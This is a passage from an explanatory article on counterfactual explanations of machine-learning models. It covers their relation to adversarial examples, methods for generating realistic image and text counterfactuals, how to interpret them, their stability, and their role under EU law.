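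These methods rely on the output being constant within each box, which is not true of neural networks in general. *Counterfactual Maps* suggests that extending the approach to other kinds of model would probably require different data structures. Guaranteeing a minimal counterfactual for a neural network requires encoding the whole network for an exact solver. Gradient or query-only search can show that an answer is valid, but not that it is the closest.

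## Keeping altered images and texts realistic

Searching over a photograph's pixel values with Wachter and colleagues' objective usually produces an image that looks the same as the original but receives a different label. This is an adversarial example, an input that resembles real data but is misclassified by the model. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. An adversarial example can be valid and minimal, but a person who compares it with the original learns nothing about what the classifier looks for.

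### Why the smallest change is usually invisible

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.005. Raising one number from 0 to 1 changes the score by only about 0.005. But changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, in whichever direction raises the score adds

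150,528 × 0.005 × 1/255 ≈ 3.

This change is enough to raise a probability from 18% to 82%, and no viewer would notice it. Its Euclidean size is about 1.5, compared with about 35 for turning a patch of 20 × 20 pixels from black to white. A search for the smallest change will therefore return the invisible one.

Freiesleben (2020) also argues, in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, that the nearest point with another label is likely to be one where the classifier is unreliable, rather than a real image of the other class. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and images of different classes are far apart in it. But the classifier assigns every point to one of a few classes, including points unlike anything in its training data. The problem is less common with tabular data, because models extrapolate better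 from a few meaningful features and researchers often add constraints that keep the altered input plausible.

Researchers still disagree about why these errors exist. Freiesleben describes one theory that attributes them to the near-linearity of many networks, as in the arithmetic above, and another in which adversarial examples lie slightly outside the real data, near tilted decision boundaries. Ilyas and colleagues instead argued in 2019 that training data contain features that predict the label well but people do not use. On their account, the classifier relies on real information and seems mistaken only from a human point of view.

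### Explanations and attacks

Wachter and colleagues described adversarial examples as counterfactuals. They thought attacks differed from counterfactual explanations mainly in using less suitable distance measures and often producing unrealistic inputs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also regard the two as formally equivalent, but say they differ in meaning, because a person can make sense of a change to "income" but not of a list of changed pixel values. They conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

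Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not equivalent, using a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. A search starting from a handwritten 3 could still find the closest image that the classifier labels as a 9. This image would be a useful counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier has made no mistake. Freiesleben therefore defines adversarial examples as misclassified but does not require this of counterfactuals. A lesser difference is that unnecessary changes don't stop an attack from working, but in a counterfactual they can make irrelevant features look like causes.

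This definition depends on the true label, which a search algorithm usually does not have. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest Euclidean change that reaches a target score s is

δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4), f(x) = −5 and s = 0, then δ = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. DeepFool, a standard attack, takes this step and repeats it when the model is not linear. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, under certain settings, Wachter and colleagues' method gives the same answer as DeepFool and another popular attack.

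They also tested neural networks trained on income and bail data, and compared how the methods ranked features by how much each was changed. The average rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. However, they let every method change every feature, so the test left out the restrictions that make practical advice differ from an attack.

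An adversarial change can also be a faithful explanation, because those pixel changes would in fact flip the classifier's output. If that seems absurd, the fault lies in the classifier's fragility. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the change may even involve features that the classifier uses on ordinary images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) takes the opposite view, that such a change provides no information about the concepts a model relies on. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Invisible changes matter to someone worried about tampering, but explaining why the classifier labels ordinary photographs as it does requires changes that could occur in such photographs.

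Requiring realism can hide a model's faults. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore puts faithfulness before plausibility, requiring a counterfactual to be typical of what the model has learned about the target class, even if that differs from the real data. To find what is typical, the method generates samples by repeatedly moving an input towards a higher score for the class while adding random noise. If the model has learned a strange version of the class, these counterfactuals should look strange too.

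### Swapping regions between real images

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) used an early method for avoiding invisible changes, which was to copy parts of real images.

1. Take the image to be explained, such as a bird that the classifier assigns to species A.
2. Choose a "distractor", an image that the classifier assigns to species B.
3. Find a region in each image such that pasting the distractor's region over the original's pushes the classifier towards B.

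The two regions together form the explanation. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they had these explanations as well as training examples. This shows that the regions contain useful information about birds, but it is weaker evidence that they show how the classifier works.

This procedure can replace a wing with a head. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) required the swapped regions to show the same part and took replacements from several distractor images. Their explanations were 27% more consistent in matching parts than those of a competing method, and about ten times faster to compute. A bird assembled from two photographs may still not look like any real bird.

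### Searching in a generator's latent space

Another approach was to search with the help of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. Its decoder G turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and an encoder E turns an image into a code. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to h(G(E(x) + δ)) ≠ h(x),

where h is the classifier. If the decoder produces only realistic images, the change should be something visible, such as a different hair colour.

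Early methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network that detects generated images, or variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and reconstruct images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that GANs are often unstable to train and that VAEs tend to produce blurry images. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes an early method, StylEx, that trained a new GAN for each classifier.

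Using a generator is not enough to distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that a counterfactual method based on a VAE and an attack based on a GAN solve the same problem if both use the same generator and can change every feature. In their tests on neural networks, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.98 to 1.00.

### Guiding a diffusion model

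Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. The network learns to predict ε from x_t, so it can start from pure noise and produce an image by removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, a researcher starts from the original image instead.

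1. Add noise up to an intermediate step, so that the broad layout survives but the details do not.
2. Remove the noise step by step, each time also pushing the image towards a higher probability of the target class y′.
3. Run the classifier on the finished image to check that its output has changed.

The push follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives

∇ log p(x | y′) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y′ | x).

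The diffusion model supplies the first term, which keeps the image realistic, and the classifier supplies the second. Starting from a noisier image allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

DiME was the first method to use a diffusion model in this way. *FiRe* (2026) explains that DiME is slow because the classifier needs clean images, so the method has to remove all the noise at each step to calculate the next change. A later method, ACE, starts with an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to make it more meaningful. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) limits the changes to regions that matter for the decision and reports running over 30 times faster than its baseline.

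### Editing one direction of a foundation model

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes DiDAE, a method that makes counterfactuals without using gradients. It requires a visual foundation model, which is a network such as CLIP that turns images into activations useful for many tasks, and a dictionary of directions v_k in the activation space. The dictionary can come from labelled attributes or from a sparse autoencoder.

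1. Compute the foundation model's activation z for the image, and store details such as pose and texture separately.
2. Fit a linear approximation of the classifier in the activation space, to find out which way along v_k leads towards the decision boundary.
3. Move z along v_k until its coefficient c_k reaches c′_k, the most extreme value found in a set of validation images: z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k.
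4. Use a diffusion model to turn z′ and the stored details into an image, and run the real classifier on it.

This method changes one direction at a time, like the activation edits described earlier, but the classifier receives a complete image rather than an edited activation. Bender and colleagues consider a counterfactual faithful if it meets three conditions.

- **Realistic image:** the counterfactual could occur among natural images of its kind.
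- **Stable neighbourhood:** realistic images very close to it also receive the new label.
- **Alignment with the boundary:** the change points in nearly the same direction as the normal, the line at right angles to the local decision boundary.

The third condition alone would not exclude adversarial examples, since the smallest change to a linear score also follows the normal. The first two exclude them, but checking any of the three directly requires knowing the full set of natural images.

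Bender and colleagues therefore use indirect tests. In one, they train a second classifier to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and check whether the counterfactual flips the predictions of both. A change that exploits a quirk of one set of weights should fail this test. They also add counterfactuals that changed only a misleading feature to the training data, retrain the classifier, and measure the "gain", which is the share of the classifier's error that retraining removes. For example, raising average accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%.

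The classifiers were trained on data with a built-in shortcut. In the face data, for example, hair colour and sex were paired the same way in 98% of the training images. The table compares DiDAE with DiME and with SCE, the strongest gradient-based method. All columns except the last are percentages.

| Task | Method | Images for which both classifiers flipped | Flips that carried over | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
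|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | DiME | 8.0 | 32.7 | 69.1 | 0.03 |
| | SCE | 92.1 | 93.4 | 90.6 | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | DiME | 19.5 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 0.02 |
| | SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 35.5 | 14.3 |
| Tumour in a tissue sample | DiME | 49.5 | 53.2 | −3.9 | 0.02 |
| | SCE | 43.0 | 78.9 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 58.3 | 61.7 | 35.0 | 0.35 |

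DiDAE is much faster, but SCE's flips carried over more often on all three tasks. Bender and colleagues point out that an adversarial pattern can pass this test if it fools every classifier trained on the same data. On faces, SCE scored 96.5% but often produced masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to gain, which they measure on real images.

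DiDAE's higher gain on faces may be partly due to its dictionary, which was built from labels for hair colour and sex, the two features at issue. The dictionary for the tumour task was built without such labels, but DiDAE's gain there varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE was run only once.

They also used DiDAE to find which of 6,144 directions affect a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. One of these directions corresponded to a view down a railway track, a previously unreported shortcut. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, many of these edits were far from minimal because they redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails.

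In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, one direction flipped the decision for 309 images according to the linear approximation. Only 4 of those flips held up when the researchers ran the real classifier on the rendered images and checked that the intended feature had changed.

### What the generator contributes

A realistic counterfactual depends on two models, the classifier and the generator. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's representation of a normal image, or a side effect of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly warns that an external encoder can introduce a bias unrelated to the classifier.

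Suppose a classifier uses only hair colour, but most of the blond people in the generator's training data wear make-up. The generator may then add make-up whenever it makes hair blond. The altered image is valid and realistic, but it wrongly suggests that the classifier uses make-up. A researcher can test this by changing the hair and the make-up separately and running the classifier on each image. Counterfactuals can also miss a feature that the classifier does use, which is harder to detect. For example, if the classifier relies on a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner and the generator cannot draw that mark, the counterfactuals would never reveal that the classifier depends on it.

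He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, create medical counterfactuals using a generator and no classifier. They separate the factors that healthy people and patients share from those that distinguish them, and swap only the distinguishing factors. This is an advantage for studying a disease, because the images do not inherit a classifier's mistakes. But because no classifier is involved, a convincing image of a healthy person made to look sick is not, by itself, evidence about any classifier.

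### Minimal edits to text

Text poses a different problem because a search cannot change a word by a small amount, and replacing words one at a time could produce nonsense. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a second network, T5, to propose fluent replacements. They first trained T5 to restore missing words in texts with a given label. In each training text, they put the label at the front and masked the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest effect on the classifier's score, as estimated from its gradients. MiCE then uses the trained T5 to edit new texts.

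1. Mask the most influential tokens and put the desired new label at the front.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each version.
3. Use binary search to find out how much to mask, between 0% and 55%. If masking 27.5% produces a flip, try about 14%, and if it does not, try about 41%. Halve the remaining range each time, for four levels in all.
4. If no version flips the output, keep the three most promising and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

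On film reviews, MiCE flipped the classifier's output every time and changed 17% of the words on average. On newsgroup topics it flipped 99% of outputs and changed 26% of the words, and on reading-comprehension questions it flipped 92% and changed 33%. An untrained editor changed 36% of the words in film reviews, so training roughly halved the size of the edits. To check fluency, Ross and colleagues measured how well a language model could predict each word from the others, and found almost no difference between the edited and original texts.

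An edited text can be fluent but odd, and the oddity can point to a flaw in the classifier. MiCE changed a classifier's verdict on a film review from positive to negative by altering little more than the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, although the rest of the review was full of praise. Among 902 edits that changed at most 5% of the words, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE had replaced ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. This suggests that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. Requiring the whole edited review to make sense might have hidden this shortcut.

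Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with people who had edited 76 reviews to reverse their sentiment. People changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only 30% of the original words that people had changed. This low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because the people aimed to change the review's meaning, while MiCE is designed to change the classifier's output. MiCE cannot guarantee that its edits are minimal, and it took about 15 seconds to edit each film review.

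### Measuring the effect of one concept

The smallest edit shows which words can flip an output, but a researcher may want to know how much a broader concept matters, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring this. People rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might become one that complains about both. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, and five people rated each text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the people checking them agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

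For a review x and its edited version x′, the effect of the concept on a model f is simply

effect = f(x′) − f(x).

Averaging this over many pairs gives the concept's overall effect. The table shows how many stars a review gained when one aspect changed from negative to positive, according to the human ratings and to a BERT model trained to predict them.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
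| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model ranked the aspects in the same order as people did, but gave service and ambiance more weight.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect on individual reviews. None did better overall than a simple baseline that looks for another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. INLP, which erases a concept by repeated projection, matched the baseline in predicting the direction of the effects but not their size.

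These pairs only approximate ideal counterfactuals. People often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect, and they may also have changed its tone or level of detail. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) add in *LIBERTy* that the reviews are short and simple, and that an editor's version is not necessarily what the original reviewer would have written after a different meal.

### Counterfactual texts written by a language model

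Language models can write altered texts far more cheaply than people can. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), for example, uses one model to remove or replace concepts in questions, then measures how another model's answers change. This works only if the rewrite changes the intended concept.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models rewrite news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the correct label would change, then asked 90 people to label a sample. With one of the two prompting methods, people found that only 42% to 67% of the rewritten film reviews had changed sentiment, depending on the model. Automatic checks were also unreliable. The best kind of judge was a language model unrelated to the one that did the rewriting and not specially trained on the task, but even the best judge's estimate of the success rate differed from people's by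 an average of 22.78 percentage points. The human labels were uncertain too, since the annotators agreed only moderately. If a rewrite fails to change the concept, an unchanged output is not evidence that the model being explained ignores that concept.

A rewrite meant to change only a text's sentiment may also alter its grammar or tone, as *RATE* (2024) notes in studying reward models, which score the answers of language models. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time, back to the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites. Suppose a negative text with spelling mistakes scores 2.0. A positive rewrite scores 3.5, but the language model has also corrected the spelling. Rewriting it back to negative gives 2.5, still with correct spelling. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original suggests that sentiment adds 1.5, while comparing the two rewrites gives 1.0. The correction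 works if both rewrites have the same side effects and if these effects on the score add to that of sentiment without interacting with it.

Toker and colleagues generate both the original text and its counterfactual from a causal model that they specify in advance, instead of editing an existing text. For a CV, the causal model determines how concepts such as race, education and experience affect one another, and a language model turns their values into text. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have the language model write the CV again with the same template, persona and random factors. The procedure is the same as in the earlier example of salary and savings, except that the researchers already know the hidden factors because they chose them.

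They built datasets on CV screening, disease detection and workplace violence, and used them to explain five models. As with the restaurant reviews, the best method was to compare similar existing texts, this time found by a specially trained model. All the methods still left much room for improvement. Models trained on the datasets responded to the concepts roughly as the causal model specified, but GPT-4o responded very little to demographic concepts such as race, possibly because of its safety training.

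These counterfactuals are exact only for the artificial process that produced them. If the language model writes in a different style when the applicant's race changes, that difference counts as part of the effect of race, even if real applicants' CVs don't differ in that way.

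## What a valid counterfactual does and does not show about a model

Anyone who can run a model on an altered input can check whether a counterfactual is valid. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) call an explanation tool "inherently faithful" if running the model shows directly whether the tool's main claim is true. One such claim is "After this edit, the model chooses action a." A claim inferred from gradients or from a simpler imitation of the model may be wrong about what the model would do.

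A valid counterfactual shows that one change flips one decision. Kim and colleagues add that it does not prove "a unique cause or a globally stable rule". Readers of an explanation usually want to conclude more, for example that a low income was the reason for a refusal, or that anyone with a higher income would be approved. These conclusions need separate tests.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

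Suppose Bank A refuses anyone who has high debt or a low income, while Bank B refuses only people who have both. An applicant with high debt and a low income applies to both banks.

| Debt | Income | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Adequate | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | Low | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | Adequate | Approve | Approve |

At Bank A, either problem is enough for a refusal, so the only valid counterfactual fixes both. At Bank B, fixing either one is enough to flip the decision.

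A fact about an applicant is necessary for a decision if changing that fact alone would change the decision. It is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever the other facts were. High debt is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this applicant's refusal at Bank A, and necessary but not sufficient at Bank B.

A counterfactual can easily suggest the wrong decision rule. If Bank B tells the applicant "you would have been approved with low debt", the applicant may conclude that Bank B refuses people with high debt, but it approves those with an adequate income. If Bank A says "you would have been approved with low debt and an adequate income", the applicant may think that Bank A refused them for the combination of high debt and inadequate income, when either alone was enough for refusal.

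A researcher can tell the banks apart by starting from the approved profile, with low debt and an adequate income, and restoring one original fact at a time. Restoring the high debt brings back the refusal at Bank A but not at Bank B. The test requires many more trials when there are more features, because showing that high debt is sufficient for refusal means trying it with every combination of the others, and ten other yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations.

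Necessity is also harder to establish when features have more than two values. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a classifier that suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the friend liked skiing, it would suggest the mountains, so changing reading to skiing gives a valid counterfactual. But if the friend liked climbing, it would still suggest the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper call part of an input a necessary reason only if every possible change to that part changes the decision. By this standard, the cinema suggestion has no necessary reason, although it has several valid counterfactuals.

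They use "sufficient reason" to mean a change that is enough to flip a decision, not a fact that is enough to produce it. The strongest kind flips the decision regardless of the other features' values. A change to low debt does this at Bank B, which approves everyone with low debt, but not at Bank A.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find a change that guarantees a different output regardless of the other features. For example, suppose a shop that serves only two countries flags an order when the billing and delivery countries differ. Changing the delivery country of a domestic order triggers the flag only if the billing country stays the same. No change to this order guarantees a flag regardless of its other features. They also find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods look only for a change that works when the input's other features stay as they are.

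### Many valid counterfactuals for one decision

Bank B could truthfully tell the applicant that low debt would have led to approval, or that an adequate income would have. Each explanation suggests a different cause. The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a bank checks for ten faults and refuses anyone with five or more. An applicant with seven faults has to correct three of them, and there are 35 ways to choose which three. A single counterfactual lists three faults and doesn't show that the other four count just as much.

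These explanations are all valid, and which one is minimal depends on the chosen distance. A lender that chooses which one to send therefore has considerable power, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns. The lender could mention an applicant's income and leave out a debt record that the applicant might have disputed.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a varied set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one. For Bank B, showing both changes would tell the applicant that either is enough. Listing the changes helps less when there are 35 alternatives, and stating the model's rule would be shorter and more complete. However, neural networks often do not follow a rule that someone can state.

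### Flips in regions without data

Models of tabular data can also give arbitrary answers for inputs unlike their training data. Suppose an overfitted model approves applicants who earn £37,500 or more, but also those who earn between £31,000 and £31,500, a range with nobody in the training data. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the closest counterfactual is an income of £31,000, which is valid only because of how the model happened to overfit. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) warns that overfitting and excessive generalisation can make counterfactuals misleading in this way when the search uses neither the real data nor any knowledge of the classifier.

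*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) calls a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a training example with the same label without crossing the model's decision boundary. In the loan example, every path from £31,000 to a real approved applicant at £40,000 passes through incomes that the model refuses, so the counterfactual is unjustified. With several features, a path can bend around a refused region, so checking only the straight line between two points is not enough.

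The researchers found that methods which explain a model after training risk producing unjustified counterfactuals. They saw no satisfactory way for such methods to be faithful to both the classifier and the real data, and concluded that using the training examples still seemed necessary. An outside auditor may not have access to those examples.

Passing the test does not guarantee that a counterfactual is meaningful. The researchers' early experiments suggested that adversarial examples can also count as justified. A barely altered image may be connected to real images of the new class by a path of strange images that the model also assigns to that class.

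An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly. The model would approve someone who earned £31,200, and a developer would want to know that. But the counterfactual is a poor explanation for an applicant, who would reasonably take it to mean that the bank wants slightly higher incomes.

### Answers that change

A minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so a small shift in the boundary can make it invalid. The bank in the earlier example scores applicants by 0.04 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 0.5 × missed payments − 1 and approves scores of 0 or above. It tells an applicant with one missed payment that an income of £37,500 would have been enough. Suppose the bank retrains the model on newer data and the constant changes from −1 to −1.05. An applicant who has since reached £37,500 now scores −0.05 and is refused again.

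The original explanation remains true of the old model but has failed as advice. A researcher can estimate this risk by retraining the model several times, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data, and counting how many of the retrained models still change their decision under the counterfactual. One remedy is to choose a counterfactual further past the decision boundary. An income of £40,000 would have passed under both versions of the bank's model, but the applicant would need a raise of £10,000 instead of £7,500.

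Explanations can also change abruptly between similar people, even if the model's output does not. Suppose the distance measure divides changes in income by £10,000 and counts each missed payment as 1. Two applicants have each missed one payment, and they earn £27,600 and £27,400.

| Income | Score | Distance to an income of £37,500 | Distance to no missed payments | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
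| £27,600 | −0.396 | 0.99 | 1 | Higher income |
| £27,400 | −0.404 | 1.01 | 1 | No missed payments |

The model scores the two applicants almost identically, but one learns that the problem was income and the other that it was a missed payment. Their explanations differ because each applicant receives only the closest counterfactual, and giving both applicants both counterfactuals would remove the difference. A researcher can detect such jumps between explanations by changing the original input slightly, repeating the search and comparing the results.

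A developer can also train a model so that its counterfactuals give a false impression of how the model makes decisions.

### Realistic to whom?

Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can hide a model's faults. Suppose two classifiers recognise handwritten digits. One has learned the shape of a 9 well, while the other accepts almost any closed loop near the top of the image. A generator that draws excellent digits could turn a 3 into the same neat 9 for both. That counterfactual would be valid for both classifiers but would hide the difference between them. A researcher can test an explanation method by applying it to two models known to differ. If the counterfactuals barely change, they probably reflect the generator more than the models.

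In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer and colleagues avoid this with ECCCo, described earlier, which relies on the model being explained rather than on a generator. ECCCo also uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of possible labels that grows when the model is less certain. It favours counterfactuals with small sets. For the second digit classifier, ECCCo should produce strange-looking 9s.

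Kim and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if the model's output confirms it. Altmeyer and colleagues also require it to be typical of what the model has learned about the class, which a valid counterfactual may not be. This stricter standard suits a developer looking for flaws in the model. But if a lender's model is badly trained, an applicant may get advice that is faithful to the model and of no practical use.

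### Hidden assumptions

Even a stable and realistic counterfactual is useful only if certain assumptions about the world hold. *The Hidden Assumptions* lists several that are easy to overlook. The table illustrates them with examples about loans.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to a real action | "Reduce your number of recent credit inquiries" may only mean waiting |
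| The training data show how changes in different features compare | Incomes may vary widely between people, yet be hard for any one person to raise |
| Features matter only to this decision | A second job raises income but leaves less time to care for a child |
| The model stays the same | The bank retrains it before the applicant applies again |
| More of a good thing never hurts | The bank approves an income of £37,500 but refuses £60,000 for a loan meant for lower earners |
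| There are only two outcomes | The applicant is approved, but at an interest rate that makes the loan unaffordable |

Researchers can check some of these assumptions on the model. For example, they can test whether more income ever hurts by running the model at a range of incomes above the recommended one. But neither the model nor its data includes the effect of a second job on someone's family, so testing the model will not reveal it.

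This leads to what the paper calls a paradox about autonomy. Counterfactuals are supposed to let people decide for themselves how to respond to a decision. But to recommend changes that suit a person's life, the lender would have to know much more about that life, and people may not want to share that information.

The paper also describes a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model secret. In the bank's two-feature model, an applicant with no missed payments needs an income of £25,000, and an applicant with one needs £37,500. Anyone who sees both explanations can work out that the bank treats a missed payment like £12,500 less income, and can predict its decision for every other applicant. Copying a complicated model would take many more counterfactuals, but each one still reveals a point near the decision boundary.

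### Predicting what the model will do

A counterfactual that gives people a good understanding of a model should help them predict the model's output on other inputs. This is called simulatability, and it is harder to achieve than validity. For example, Bank B's explanation about low debt is true, but it could lead a reader to predict the wrong decision for a person with high debt and an adequate income.

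People's opinions of an explanation do not measure simulatability. Amgoud and Cooper cite research by Byrne suggesting that people often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. This preference is a reason to offer counterfactuals, but it is evidence of plausibility, not understanding. Goyal and colleagues' bird study did not measure simulatability either, since it tested whether people could identify species.

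Kim and colleagues measured simulatability using a language model instead of human participants. They studied three networks trained to play Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources and makes tools. Training rewarded one network for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. Their method, FAX, explains a network's decisions in words.

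1. A language model collects evidence from explanation tools and drafts an answer to a question such as why the network made a pickaxe instead of a sword.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and finds those without reliable evidence.
3. It tests these by editing the state of the game, or by finding counterfactuals, and running the network. If a claim names iron as the reason for an action, removing the iron should change the action.
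4. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or hedges the rest.

To score an explanation, a language model read it and wrote five predictions, each giving a change to the game and the action the network should then take. A program made each change and ran the network to check the prediction. The table gives the average results for 41 questions, each answered three times. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 1.

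| Method | Share of predictions correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with no tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, claims not tested | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general instruction to reflect and revise | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The untested explanations read as well as the tested ones but were much less accurate. Rewriting alone did not help. When the researchers rescored FAX and the reflection method on identical drafts, FAX was ahead by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

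This is good evidence for checking an explanation's claims against the model, but it does not isolate the value of counterfactuals, because FAX also uses ordinary edits. More than half of the predictions based on FAX were still wrong. The predictions came from each explanation's own claims, so the test may have been easier for an explanation that made a few simple claims than for one that described a broader strategy.

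Kim and colleagues did not run a study with people, and say one is needed to confirm that the gains improve human understanding. Such a study would have to avoid questions that can often be answered correctly without access to the model, which was a problem in their second experiment. They used familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, and scored whether an explanation predicted the direction in which an edit would move the model's output. Random guessing gives 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. It could guess, for instance, that more previous crimes would raise a predicted risk of reoffending.

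The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained the classifier. The language model without access did worse, while FAX scored 0.71. People also have expectations about credit and crime, so the explanations may contribute little to high accuracy in a user study. A sound study would compare participants who saw explanations with a group that saw none, and include cases where the model's predictions go against common sense.

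### Counterfactuals in EU law

The most relevant EU ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". It also supplied information suggesting that CK's credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

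The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

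For credit profiles like CK's, the Court said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The Court came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it left the decision to the national court and did not require them or say that one is enough. At Bank B, a letter that mentioned only debt would omit the bank's use of income. A set of counterfactuals covering both would come closer to the Court's general standard.

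CK's case also shows why validity matters. A researcher can run the model on an altered input, but a customer usually cannot and has to trust the company's account. Under the Court's ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion on access to trade secrets. An authority that obtained the model could check a counterfactual by running the model on it.

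The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those in point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

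Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR provision at issue in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system.

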